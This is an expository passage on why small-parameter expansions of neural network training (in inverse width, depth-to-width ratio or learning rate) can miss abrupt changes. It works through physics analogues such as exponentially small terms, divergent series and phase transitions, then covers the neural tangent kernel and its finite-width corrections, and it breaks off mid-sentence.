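# Abrupt changes in neural network training that small-parameter expansions miss

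## Training a network and approximating it with a small parameter

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the function does something useful. Nobody can solve the equations of training exactly for networks of practical size, so theorists approximate the solution. They start from an idealised network they can solve, most often an infinitely wide one, and add corrections in rising powers of some small quantity. This works well for gradual change. But training also produces sudden changes, and it is far from obvious that a few small corrections to a smooth starting point can reproduce them.

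### Networks, loss and gradient descent

The simplest kind of network takes a list of $d$ numbers as its input and passes it through a sequence of layers, each containing $n$ neurons. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$,

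$$z_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}^{(l)}\, z_j^{(l-1)}\Big),$$

where the $W$'s are the weights and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The number of neurons per layer, $n$, is the width of the network, and the number of layers, $L$, is its depth. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, the whole network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of the input $x$. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, already counted more than 100 billion parameters in the largest networks of the time. Widths are far smaller: Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, give about a thousand as typical for a network of this simple kind.

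Training starts from random weights, each drawn independently from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance proportional to $1/n$. A neuron adds up $n$ independent terms, whose variances add, so the $1/n$ scaling keeps the typical size of the sum the same however wide the layer is.

The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on its $P$ training examples, for instance the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct answers. Its gradient, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step the other way:

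$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Practitioners usually compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth path that obeys the differential equation $d\theta/dt = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, an idealisation called gradient flow. Ringel and colleagues point out that a learning rate in gradient flow only changes how fast training follows this path, whereas in real gradient descent it can change the behaviour qualitatively. Gradient flow therefore leaves out every effect that depends on step size, and theorists have to add these effects back as corrections in $\eta$.

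### Why theorists look for a small parameter

Nothing in this procedure is hidden. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and that the obstacle is complexity. Roberts and Yaida make the obstacle concrete by writing the trained network, with final weights $\theta^\star$, as a Taylor series around its initial weights (schematically, as if there were only one weight):

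$$f_{\text{trained}}(x) = f_0(x) + f_0'(x)\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f_0''(x)\,\Delta^2 + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network, the primes mark derivatives with respect to the weight, and $\Delta$ is how far training moves the weight. The series generally has infinitely many terms, and more of them matter the further the weights move. Every term is random because the initial weights are random. Worse, $\theta^\star$ depends on the random initial weights, all those derivatives, the training algorithm and the data.

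Physics has long experience with systems that have too many parts to follow one by one. Simon and colleagues cite the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which nevertheless describes real parcels of gas. The law also neglects the forces between molecules, so it becomes exact only as the density $\rho$ (in moles per unit volume) goes to zero. At higher density one adds corrections:

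$$\frac{\text{pressure}}{\rho R T} = 1 + B\rho + C\rho^2 + \dots$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $R$ is the gas constant, and $B$ and $C$ depend on the temperature and the kind of gas. $B$ accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules and $C$ for interactions among three. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the first correction is about half a percent, and for most purposes one can ignore the rest.

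But when a gas below its critical temperature is compressed to a certain pressure, it condenses, and its density jumps to that of a liquid. A sum of three terms gives a smooth curve of pressure against density, with no jump. If $B$ is negative, $C$ is positive and $B^2 > 3C$, however, the curve rises, dips and rises again. A single pressure can then correspond to three densities: a gas-like one, a liquid-like one and an unstable one in between. So a short series of smooth terms may contain signs of an abrupt change, even if liquid densities are well outside the range where the series is reliable.

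For networks, the counterpart of zero density is infinite width. Let $n$ grow without limit while $L$ stays fixed, with the weights scaled in the standard way, and all three of Roberts and Yaida's difficulties disappear. The second and higher derivatives drop out, the remaining terms follow simple distributions, and the equations of training become linear, with a solution in closed form. The price is that the hidden layers keep the random features they started with, so the network learns no new internal representation of its inputs. (Other ways of scaling the weights avoid this, at the cost of harder equations.) To get representation learning back, Roberts and Yaida expand in $1/n$:

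$$p(f^\star) = p^{\{0\}}(f^\star) + \frac{p^{\{1\}}(f^\star)}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\right),$$

where $p(f^\star)$ is the distribution of trained networks over random starts. The $1/n$ term requires derivatives up to the third, which is laborious but possible. It also turns out that depth matters as much as width: the relative size of successive terms goes as $L/n$.

### Controlled and uncontrolled approximations

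An error is $O(1/n^2)$ in the width $n$ if it is at most $c/n^2$ once $n$ is large enough, for some constant $c$ independent of $n$. Doubling the width cuts this bound by a factor of four. An approximation with such a bound is controlled. Fillion and Corless (2022) insist in *Perturbation Theory* that the number of terms stays fixed while the small quantity shrinks, because adding ever more terms at a fixed value of the small quantity is a different operation and can diverge.

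An expansion can be controlled in the limit of large $n$ and still be inaccurate at a particular width, because the constant $c$ does not depend on $n$ but may depend on everything else. Ringel and colleagues find that each term of the $1/n$ series for a trained network involves sums over the training examples, which makes the series converge poorly unless the number of examples $P$ is much smaller than $n$. Practical training sets rarely satisfy that condition at widths around a thousand. Roberts and Yaida are more hopeful and expect the first correction to describe most practical networks well, on the grounds that these have a small ratio of depth to width, $L/n$. Roberts and Yaida thus compare width with depth, while Ringel and colleagues compare it with the number of examples. A network of width 1,000 trained on a million examples easily meets the condition on depth but is far from meeting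 the condition on the number of examples.

An uncontrolled approximation has no such guarantee. The standard example is to treat two quantities as independent because nobody knows how they are related, which replaces the average of their product with the product of their averages, $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with prime numbers. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are treated as independent, there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs. Known corrections raise this estimate by only about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The calculation is the same in both cases, so it can't show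 which estimate is accurate.

Theories of neural networks often assume independence, an approximation that can be controlled when the weights are random but uncontrolled after training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in a wide network with random weights, the correlation between two different neurons in a layer is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width. Ignoring this correlation therefore gives a first approximation with a known error, which further terms can reduce. Training builds features by amplifying these correlations, so the $1/\sqrt{n}$ estimate no longer applies.

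Uncontrolled approximations can still be useful. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified theory of two-layer networks that predicts fairly well when feature learning sets in, but badly underestimates how much performance on new data improves afterwards. The researchers found this shortfall by comparing the theory with trained networks, and traced it to a self-reinforcing selection of input features that the simplified theory leaves out.

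### Averaging over weights and averaging over inputs

The distribution $p(f^\star)$ above describes a population of networks, one for each random start. Theories of this kind fix an input and average over the weights. Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, gives the usual justification: different draws of the weights produce different functions, and there is no reason in advance to prefer one of them, so it is natural to study averages across initialisations. By contrast, someone who has trained a particular model has fixed weights and wants to know how the model behaves on average over the inputs it will receive. Wu and colleagues borrow terms from statistical physics, calling the average over weights "annealed" and the average over inputs at fixed weights "quenched".

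An average over random weights can differ substantially from an average over inputs. Suppose an untrained network has $n$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU neurons, and every weight has variance $2/n$. Flipping the sign of all the output weights flips the sign of the output, and both versions are equally likely, so the average over weights is exactly zero at every input. If the weights are instead fixed and the average is over random Gaussian inputs, each hidden neuron has an average activity of about 0.56, so the average output is about 0.56 times the sum of the $n$ output weights. That sum has variance 2, so a typical network has an average output about 0.8 away from zero, and making the network wider does not reduce this difference.

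A theory of the population can predict the 0.8, as a measure of scatter, but not the sign for a particular network. For some quantities this does not matter, because the scatter vanishes as $n$ grows and any one wide network represents the whole population. Halverson shows that this happens to the neural tangent kernel, the matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random draw.

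Most theory of wide networks concerns averages over weights, but estimating how often a particular trained model will make a rare, serious mistake requires an average over inputs. The usual method is to run the model on many random inputs and count the mistakes, which is of little use when the mistake is much rarer than one in the number of runs. Wu and colleagues instead estimate the average from the weights. Their mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$ when they keep $K$ orders of statistics, but their guarantee covers only untrained networks.

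### The abrupt events

Several kinds of sudden change recur in experiments and in solvable models. The loss may plateau for a long time and then drop quickly. A network may switch from one kind of solution to another as the noise or the amount of data crosses a threshold. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to give correct answers on unseen ones only much later. In transformers, the architecture behind large language models, a circuit (a set of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation) can form within a short stretch of training. Some abilities of language models are nearly absent at one scale but appear within a narrow range of larger scales.

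The claim to test is that no finite number of terms in an expansion in inverse width, depth-to-width ratio or learning rate can show these abrupt changes. This is intuitively plausible, because the standard series starts from a network whose features never move, and each correction is smooth. The work of Göring and colleagues appears to support the claim, since their networks align abruptly with the target function at finite width, while the infinite-width version of the same theory has no such transition. They derived the transition from a self-consistent equation, in which the unknown appears on both sides, rather than by summing powers of $1/n$.

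An effect absent from the leading term or the first correction may still appear in later ones. *Lecture notes: From Gaussian processes to feature learning* (2026) mentions an earlier result on deep linear networks (networks without the nonlinear function), where feature learning affects the error on new data only from the second order onwards, so a first-order expansion would miss it. Whether an expansion captures a jump also depends on the limit it starts from. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), the width grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$, and in that limit, before any corrections, features become learnable one at a time in a series of sharp transitions as the data increase.

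An effect is called "non-perturbative" when no finite number of terms in an expansion can produce it, so the word only has meaning relative to a specific expansion. Under gradient flow, a finite network with a smooth activation function changes continuously, so even an abrupt drop in its loss is steep but not a true jump. A truncated series has to predict when the drop happens and how steep it is, to within a stated error.

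## Three ways an effect can escape every finite order

A sum of smooth corrections can miss an effect because the effect is smaller than any power of the small parameter, happens too late, or belongs to a different state from the one the expansion starts from. Each case has an example simple enough to solve exactly, so we can compare the series with the correct answer.

### Terms smaller than every power

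Take the function $e^{-1/g}$ for small positive $g$. Its derivative is $e^{-1/g}/g^2$, and all its higher derivatives likewise consist of $e^{-1/g}$ multiplied by powers of $1/g$. As $g$ shrinks, the exponential falls faster than any power of $1/g$ grows, so the function and all its derivatives go to zero. The Taylor series at $g=0$ is therefore

$$e^{-1/g} \sim 0 + 0\,g + 0\,g^2 + 0\,g^3 + \dots$$

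The function $e^{-1/g}$ is about 0.00005 at $g=0.1$, 0.007 at $g=0.2$ and 0.37 at $g=1$, but its series converges to zero. *The Devil's Invention* (Boyd, 1999) gives a less obvious case, $\sqrt{1+g}+e^{-1/g}$, whose series converges for $g$ below 1 to the square root alone. At $g=0.5$ the series gives 1.22 while the function equals 1.36, and computing more coefficients would never reveal the difference.

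Superconductivity is a physical example. Some metals lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. In the theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer (BCS), a weak attraction binds electrons into pairs, and disturbing the paired state costs a minimum energy, the gap. *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (2019) gives the standard result,

$$E_{\text{gap}} \approx 2\hbar\omega_D\, e^{-1/g},$$

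where $\hbar\omega_D$ is roughly the highest energy of the crystal's vibrations, and $g$ is the strength of the attraction times the density of available electron states. Halving $g$ from 0.2 to 0.1 shrinks the gap by a factor of about 150. The critical temperature contains the same exponential. An expansion in $g$ around the ordinary metal therefore predicts, at every order, that there is no gap and that the metal never becomes superconducting.

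*Introduction to superfluidity* (2014) explains why the expansion fails even when the attraction is very weak. In that case, the equation that determines the gap reduces to $1/g = \ln(2\hbar\omega_D/E_{\text{gap}})$. The logarithm grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so some gap above zero satisfies the equation however small $g$ is.

Exponentially small terms can also matter even when they are tiny. In a weak electric field of strength $g$ (in suitable units), the electron of a hydrogen atom eventually escapes, at a rate governed by $e^{-2/(3g)}$. Boyd points out that this term completely controls the atom's lifetime. A power series in $g$ gives a small shift in the atom's energy but an infinite lifetime.

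### Series that improve and then worsen

Most series in physics do not converge at all, yet many of them are useful. A standard example, which goes back to Euler, is

$$S(g) = \int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-t}}{1+gt}\,dt \;\sim\; 1 - g + 2g^2 - 6g^3 + 24g^4 - \dots,$$

where the coefficient of $g^k$ is $k!$ with alternating sign. Each term is $kg$ times the size of the one before it. At $g=0.1$ the terms therefore shrink until $k$ reaches 10 and grow from then on. The exact value is 0.91563, and the partial sums behave as follows.

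| Highest power kept | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90000 | −0.016 |
| 3 | 0.91400 | −0.0016 |
| 9 | 0.91546 | −0.00018 |
| 15 | 0.91484 | −0.00079 |
| 20 | 0.93194 | +0.016 |
| 25 | −0.19594 | −1.1 |

Boyd traces the problem to the step in the derivation that replaces $1/(1+gt)$ with $1 - gt + g^2t^2 - \dots$. This expansion is valid only for $t$ below $1/g$, but the integral runs to infinity. The part of the integral beyond $t=1/g$ is at most $e^{-1/g}/2$, or about 0.00002 at $g=0.1$. That is why the first several terms are so accurate and why the accuracy eventually stops improving. The smallest error the partial sums can reach is about $\sqrt{\pi/2g}\;e^{-1/g}$, or 0.00018 for the same $g$.

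A series is asymptotic to a function if, for any fixed number of terms, the error shrinks faster than the last power kept as $g$ goes to zero. Every truncation is therefore a controlled approximation, even if the full series diverges. When it does diverge, adding terms at fixed $g$ can reduce the error only to a certain floor, and getting below that floor requires a smaller $g$. The usual rule is to stop at the smallest term. Mariño (2012), in *Lectures on non-perturbative effects in large N gauge theories*, applies this rule to a similar integral and finds that the best stopping point falls from order 12 at $g=0.02$ to order 5 at $g=0.05$.

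The size of the floor reflects a limit on how precisely the series determines the function. Adding a multiple of $e^{-A/g}$ to the function, with $A$ positive, leaves its asymptotic series unchanged. Mariño shows that when the coefficients grow like $k!/A^k$, the best truncation has an error of order $e^{-A/g}$, with the same $A$.

The physicist Freeman Dyson gave a general reason to expect divergence. If a power series converges at some positive $g$, it also converges at every negative value closer to zero. One example is a quantum particle on a spring, with an extra energy $gx^4$ at distance $x$ from the centre. *Convergent and Divergent Series in Physics* (2017) gives its lowest energy as $\frac12 + \frac34 g - \frac{21}{8}g^2 + \frac{333}{16}g^3 - \dots$. If $g$ is even slightly negative, the extra term outweighs the spring's energy at large distances and the particle escapes, so there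 is no lowest energy for the series to converge to. The series does diverge for every nonzero $g$, though this argument doesn't quite prove it, because the series could converge to something else.

### An effect that happens too late

The logistic equation describes a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size and levels off at 1:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u), \qquad u(0)=\varepsilon.$$

The strength of a feature in a simple linear network with small initial weights can obey an equation of this form. The exact solution is

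$$u(t) = \frac{\varepsilon e^t}{1+\varepsilon(e^t-1)},$$

which reaches one half at $t=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ that is 6.907, and for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ it is 13.8. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 4.4 units of time in both cases. The smaller the starting value, the longer the plateau, and the more sudden the rise looks in comparison.

Now expand in $\varepsilon$ at a fixed time:

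$$u(t) = \varepsilon e^t - \varepsilon^2 e^t(e^t-1) + \varepsilon^3 e^t(e^t-1)^2 - \dots$$

Each term is $-\varepsilon(e^t-1)$ times the one before, so the series converges only while $\varepsilon(e^t-1)<1$, which means until $t=\ln(1+1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, this limit is 6.909, which is 0.002 after the midpoint of the rise.

| Time | Exact $u$ | One term | Two terms | Three terms |
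|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.130 |
| 6.907 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.749 | 2.98 | −5.90 | 20.6 |

At time 5, the sum of the first three terms is accurate to within 1%. At the midpoint, the partial sums alternate between nearly 1 and nearly 0, and by time 8 they are useless.

The series fails here because the formula for the exact solution becomes infinite at a negative starting value, $\varepsilon=-1/(e^t-1)$, and a power series in $\varepsilon$ cannot converge further from zero than the nearest such point, whether positive or negative. The exact solution is still smooth at $t=6.909$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. For any fixed time, the expansion is accurate if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but shrinking $\varepsilon$ also delays the rise, so the rise always stays near the edge of the region where the series works. This case involves no exponentially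 small term, and none of the coefficients is zero.

### Two competing states

Suppose a system has $N$ parts and two possible states. If each part contributes a factor $e^{-f_1}$ to the weight of state 1 and $e^{-f_2}$ to that of state 2, the total weights are $e^{-Nf_1}$ and $e^{-Nf_2}$. Writing $\delta=f_2-f_1$, the probability of finding the system in state 2 is

$$p_2 = \frac{e^{-Nf_2}}{e^{-Nf_1}+e^{-Nf_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{N\delta}}.$$

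Suppose an outside condition, such as the temperature or the amount of data, moves $\delta$ from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$. With $N=10$, state 2's share rises gradually from 0.27 to 0.73. With $N=100$, the same small change in the states' relative merit replaces state 1 almost entirely with state 2, whose share rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995. Most of that rise happens while $\delta$ is within about 0.02 of zero.

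A theorist who starts from state 1 and expands in $1/N$ gets a series for the average of any measurable quantity $x$. While $\delta$ is positive, the full answer has the form

$$\langle x\rangle = \Big(x_1 + \frac{a}{N} + \frac{b}{N^2}+\dots\Big) + e^{-N\delta}\Big(x_2 - x_1+\dots\Big) + \dots,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the values of $x$ in the two states. With $g=1/N$ the exponential becomes $e^{-\delta/g}$, so state 2 contributes nothing to the series at any order. When $\delta$ turns negative, the terms in the first bracket barely change. They go on describing state 1 accurately, although at $\delta=-0.1$ and $N=100$ the system is in that state only about once in 22,000 times.

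These shares apply only if the system has had time to reach equilibrium. Clean water can stay liquid well below its freezing point, and while it does, an expansion around the liquid is the right one to use.

Physicists call this kind of switch a first-order phase transition, and they call a quantity such as $x$ that distinguishes the two states an order parameter. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derive such transitions for networks in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, with the input dimension $d$ in the role of $N$.

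### Why a true jump needs an infinite system

For any finite $N$, $p_2$ is a smooth function of $\delta$. Its slope at $\delta=0$ is $-N/4$, which is steep for large $N$ but finite. The curve becomes a step only in the limit of infinite $N$. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) gives the general argument. The properties of a system in equilibrium follow from the sum of the weights of all its configurations. A finite sum of exponentials is positive and smooth, so its logarithm is also smooth and no measurable quantity can jump. An infinite sum of smooth terms need not be smooth. At a meeting in 1937, physicists could not agree on whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

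The two-state example also shows how a finite system approaches a jump. The sum $e^{-Nf_1}+e^{-Nf_2}$ is zero only at imaginary values of $\delta$, namely $\pm i\pi/N,\ \pm 3i\pi/N$ and so on. For $N=100$ the nearest of these zeros are only 0.03 from the real axis, and they approach $\delta=0$ as $N$ grows. Yang and Lee proposed this picture as a general account of phase transitions, in which the zeros reach the real axis only in the infinite limit. At finite $N$, the zeros restrict the convergence of the Taylor series for $p_2$ in powers of $\delta$ to $|\delta|<\pi/N$, a range that shrinks as the system grows.

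### Remedies

When the coefficients contain enough information, one can combine them in a way other than adding up the terms, which is called resummation. The simplest version for Euler's series is to stop the sum where the terms stop shrinking and add half of the next term. At $g=0.1$, adding half of the tenth-order term to the ninth-order sum cuts the error from 0.00018 to 0.000004. Another method uses a Padé approximant, a ratio of two polynomials whose expansion has the same first few coefficients as the series. At $g=1$, the first five terms of Euler's series add up to 20. The ratio of two quadratics that matches those five terms gives 0.615, and the exact value is 0.596.

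Borel summation goes further by replacing each $k!$ with the integral $\int_0^\infty e^{-t}t^k\,dt$ and carrying out the sum before the integral. For Euler's series this recovers $S(g)$ exactly. *Introductory Lectures on Resurgence* (Dunne, 2025) covers the case where all the signs are positive and the integrand becomes infinite at $t=1/g$. The integration path can pass that point on either side in the complex plane, and the two results differ by a multiple of $e^{-1/g}$. Choosing between them, or averaging them, takes information from outside the series, such as a symmetry or a boundary condition. But the size of the difference shows what sort of term is missing. In many problems the late coefficients of the series also determine the corrections that multiply the missing exponential, and the theory of resurgence uses this link.

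None of these methods can recover $e^{-1/g}$ from its Taylor series, because every term in that series is zero. One can instead include the exponential from the start by expanding in both $g$ and $e^{-A/g}$, treated as independent small quantities. This double expansion is called a trans-series. Mariño notes that the overall size of the exponential part usually remains undetermined until a further condition fixes it.

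For the logistic equation, the remedy is to measure time from the rise. Let $\tau = t-\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so that $\varepsilon e^t=e^\tau$. Then

$$u = \frac{e^\tau}{1-\varepsilon+e^\tau} = \frac{e^\tau}{1+e^\tau} + \varepsilon\,\frac{e^\tau}{(1+e^\tau)^2} + \dots$$

The leading term contains the whole rise, and for $\varepsilon=0.001$ its error never exceeds about 0.00025. Well before the rise it reduces to $e^\tau=\varepsilon e^t$, the first term of the original expansion, so the two descriptions join smoothly. In harder problems each timescale has its own equation, and one must solve these equations separately and match the solutions where they overlap. This method is called singular perturbation theory. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) apply it to the plateaus of a wide network.

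Resummation also works for the logistic equation. The exact solution is a ratio of two polynomials in $\varepsilon$, so a Padé approximant reconstructs it from the first two terms of the series. At time 8, where those terms add up to −5.90, the approximant gives the correct 0.749. The series contained the information about the rise, but adding up its terms was a bad way to extract it. Few real problems are this simple, and a Padé approximant built from only a few coefficients usually has no known error bound.

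Expanding around both competing states makes it possible to compare them. Each state has an ordinary series in $1/N$, and the switch happens where their total weights are equal. Corrections move this point slightly. If state 2 has ten times as many configurations as state 1, its weight is multiplied by ten, and at $N=100$ the weights become equal at $\delta=\ln(10)/100\approx 0.023$ instead of zero. State 2 is hard to discover because the series around state 1 contains no trace of it at any finite order. Finding it takes a guess, a simulation or an equation that has both states as solutions.

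Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer needed a guess of this kind. According to *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023), they succeeded where others had failed partly because they used a variational method, in which they wrote down a trial state with the electrons already paired and adjusted it to minimise the energy. The exponential then appears in the leading approximation, and only a calculation that starts from unpaired electrons fails to produce it.

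### Abrupt and non-perturbative are different properties

An effect is non-perturbative only relative to a particular expansion, so expanding around a different point or holding a different quantity fixed can capture an effect that the original expansion misses. Even $e^{-1/g}$ has a Taylor series around $g=1$, and its first three terms give 0.4341 at $g=1.2$, where the exact value is 0.4346. Similarly, no partial sum in $\varepsilon$ captures the logistic rise at a fixed late time, but the rise appears at leading order when the shifted time $\tau$ is held fixed.

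An effect can also be non-perturbative without being abrupt. The superconducting gap increases smoothly as the attraction between electrons gets stronger, but it is absent from every order of the expansion in $g$.

Conversely, an abrupt change can appear in the first term. Dunne describes a model of random $N\times N$ matrices, due to Gross, Witten and Wadia, in which a coupling $\lambda$ controls an order parameter. At infinite $N$ the order parameter equals $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ for $\lambda$ below 1 and exactly zero above it, so the leading term of the expansion in $1/N$ already contains a sharp phase transition at $\lambda=1$. Exponentially small terms matter mainly within a distance of order $N^{-2/3}$ of the transition, which is about 0.04 on either side at $N=100$. In this region the exponentials stop being small and the ordinary series breaks down on both sides of the transition. A separate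 expansion with a rescaled $\lambda$ describes how the finite system rounds off the transition there.

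## Expansions in width and depth

The most developed expansion for neural networks is in inverse width, $1/n$. It centres on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which stays constant during training in an infinitely wide network. At finite width the kernel changes during training, and the $1/n$ corrections describe how much.

### The neural tangent kernel

Take the loss to be half the average squared error over the $P$ training examples, and write $r_\alpha = f(x_\alpha)-y_\alpha$ for the error on example $\alpha$. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at the rate

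$$\frac{d\theta_\mu}{dt} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{P} r_\alpha\,\frac{\partial f(x_\alpha)}{\partial\theta_\mu}.$$

The output at an input $x$ changes only because the weights do. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{P}\Theta(x,x_\alpha)\,r_\alpha, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

Here $\nabla_\theta f$ is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights, and $\Theta$ is the NTK. $\Theta(x, x')$ is large when the same changes to the weights move the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ in the same direction, so correcting an error at one also moves the other. The equation is exact at any width, but it can't be solved by itself because $\Theta$ depends on the weights, which change during training.

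If $\Theta$ keeps its initial value $\Theta_0$, the equation becomes linear, and the errors on the training set are

$$r(t) = e^{-\Theta_0 t/P}\,r(0).$$

Here $\Theta_0$ is the $P\times P$ matrix of kernel values between training examples. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ decays as $e^{-\lambda_i t/P}$, so the training loss is a sum of decaying exponentials with positive coefficients. Such a sum falls fastest at the start and ever more slowly after that. A network with a constant kernel therefore cannot have a plateau in its training loss followed by a sudden drop. If the eigenvalues differ widely, the loss can look like a staircase on a logarithmic time axis, but each drop takes about as long as the wait before it.

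### Why the kernel freezes at infinite width

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show the reason:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x).$$

The weights $v_i$ and $u_i$ now start with variance 1, and the factor $1/\sqrt n$ stands in front of the sum instead of in the variance. This "NTK parametrisation" gives the same untrained network as before and affects training only through the learning rates.

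The factor $1/\sqrt n$ makes the output's sensitivity to each weight about $1/\sqrt n$, and gradient flow moves each weight by about the same amount. Each weight's movement therefore changes the output by about $1/\sqrt n\times 1/\sqrt n$, and $n$ such changes can add up to order 1. At a width of 10,000, it is enough for the weights to move by about 1% of their typical size. The kernel, however, is an average over neurons, and each neuron's contribution barely changes. These changes have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the kernel's total change is of order $1/n$.

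Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) report in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* that, for a fixed training set, the network stays within $O(1/\sqrt n)$ of its linear approximation throughout training if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is positive and the learning rate is below a critical value. Above that rate, the kernel of even a very wide network can change substantially, an effect known as the catapult. If the data and the starting distribution stay the same while the width grows, sudden drops in the training loss must eventually disappear. They can persist only if something else changes with the width or the width is still too small for the data.

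### The hierarchy behind the corrections

To find out how the kernel changes, one can differentiate it in the same way as the output. This introduces a new quantity with three inputs, whose rate of change involves another with four, and so on. With $O_1=f$ and $O_2=\Theta$, the definition and the equation of motion are

$$O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_{s+1}) = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial O_s}{\partial\theta_\mu}\frac{\partial f(x_{s+1})}{\partial\theta_\mu}, \qquad \frac{dO_s}{dt} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_\alpha O_{s+1}(\dots,x_\alpha)\,r_\alpha.$$

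*Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) calls this endless chain the neural tangent hierarchy. The hierarchy becomes useful once its higher members are small enough to ignore.

In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) used Feynman diagrams, which physicists draw to keep track of the many terms in an average over Gaussian variables. By counting powers of $n$ in these diagrams, they conjectured that averages involving $O_3$ or $O_4$ are at most of order $1/n$, those involving $O_5$ or $O_6$ are at most of order $1/n^2$, and so on. They proved the rule for linear networks and some special nonlinear ones, and tested it on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. For the average that sets the kernel's initial rate of change, the predicted power of $n$ is $-1$, and the fitted powers were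 $-0.98$ for linear networks, $-1.03$ for ReLU and $-1.01$ for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

To calculate the training dynamics to order $1/n$, we set $O_5$ to zero, which holds $O_4$ at its initial value, and take the errors $r_\alpha$ from the frozen-kernel solution. Integrating once gives $O_3$ over time, a second integration gives the kernel, and a third gives the corrected output. Late in training the errors still decay exponentially, but at rates set by a slightly different kernel, $\Theta_0+\Theta^{(1)}$, where $\Theta^{(1)}$ is of order $1/n$ and depends on the data.

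Bahri and colleagues describe this as "weak" feature learning. The network's internal features adapt to the task, but the kernel changes little relative to its initial value. Roberts and Yaida add that the trained network now depends on the learning algorithm, which it does not at infinite width. Both effects improve on the frozen kernel, but neither produces a plateau followed by a drop, because the correction only slightly adjusts a solution made of decaying exponentials.

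Dyer and Gur-Ari's counting gives the power of $n$ in an average but not its coefficient. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) gave rules for calculating these coefficients layer by layer for the outputs, the kernel and the tensors that drive the kernel's change. They proved that the rules work at every order in $1/n$ and programmed the first-order equations for arbitrary inputs. For networks with GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, they compared the predicted average kernels with averages over 100,000 to a million random networks. The first-order results agreed with the samples down to widths of about 20. They also proved that for ReLU the average kernel of an input with itself, $\Theta(x,x)$, has no finite-width correction.

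These results are strong for networks at initialisation, which is where Guillen and colleagues evaluate the kernels. The agreement at width 20 therefore does not show that a first-order theory predicts how a trained network of that width behaves.

### A case with an exact solution

The hierarchy normally goes on forever, but Bahri and colleagues discuss a network in which it closes. It has one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a single training example with input 1, so that $f=v\cdot u/\sqrt n$. Its kernel is one number, $\lambda=(|u|^2+|v|^2)/n$, which starts near 2. For a target $y$, gradient flow gives

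$$\frac{df}{dt} = \lambda\,(y-f), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{4}{n}\,f\,(y-f).$$

The higher tensors are $O_3=4f/n$, $O_4=4\lambda/n$, $O_5=16f/n^2$ and so on, exactly as Dyer and Gur-Ari's rule predicts. The two equations also imply that $\lambda^2-4f^2/n$ never changes. A network that starts with an output near zero and learns its target therefore ends with the kernel

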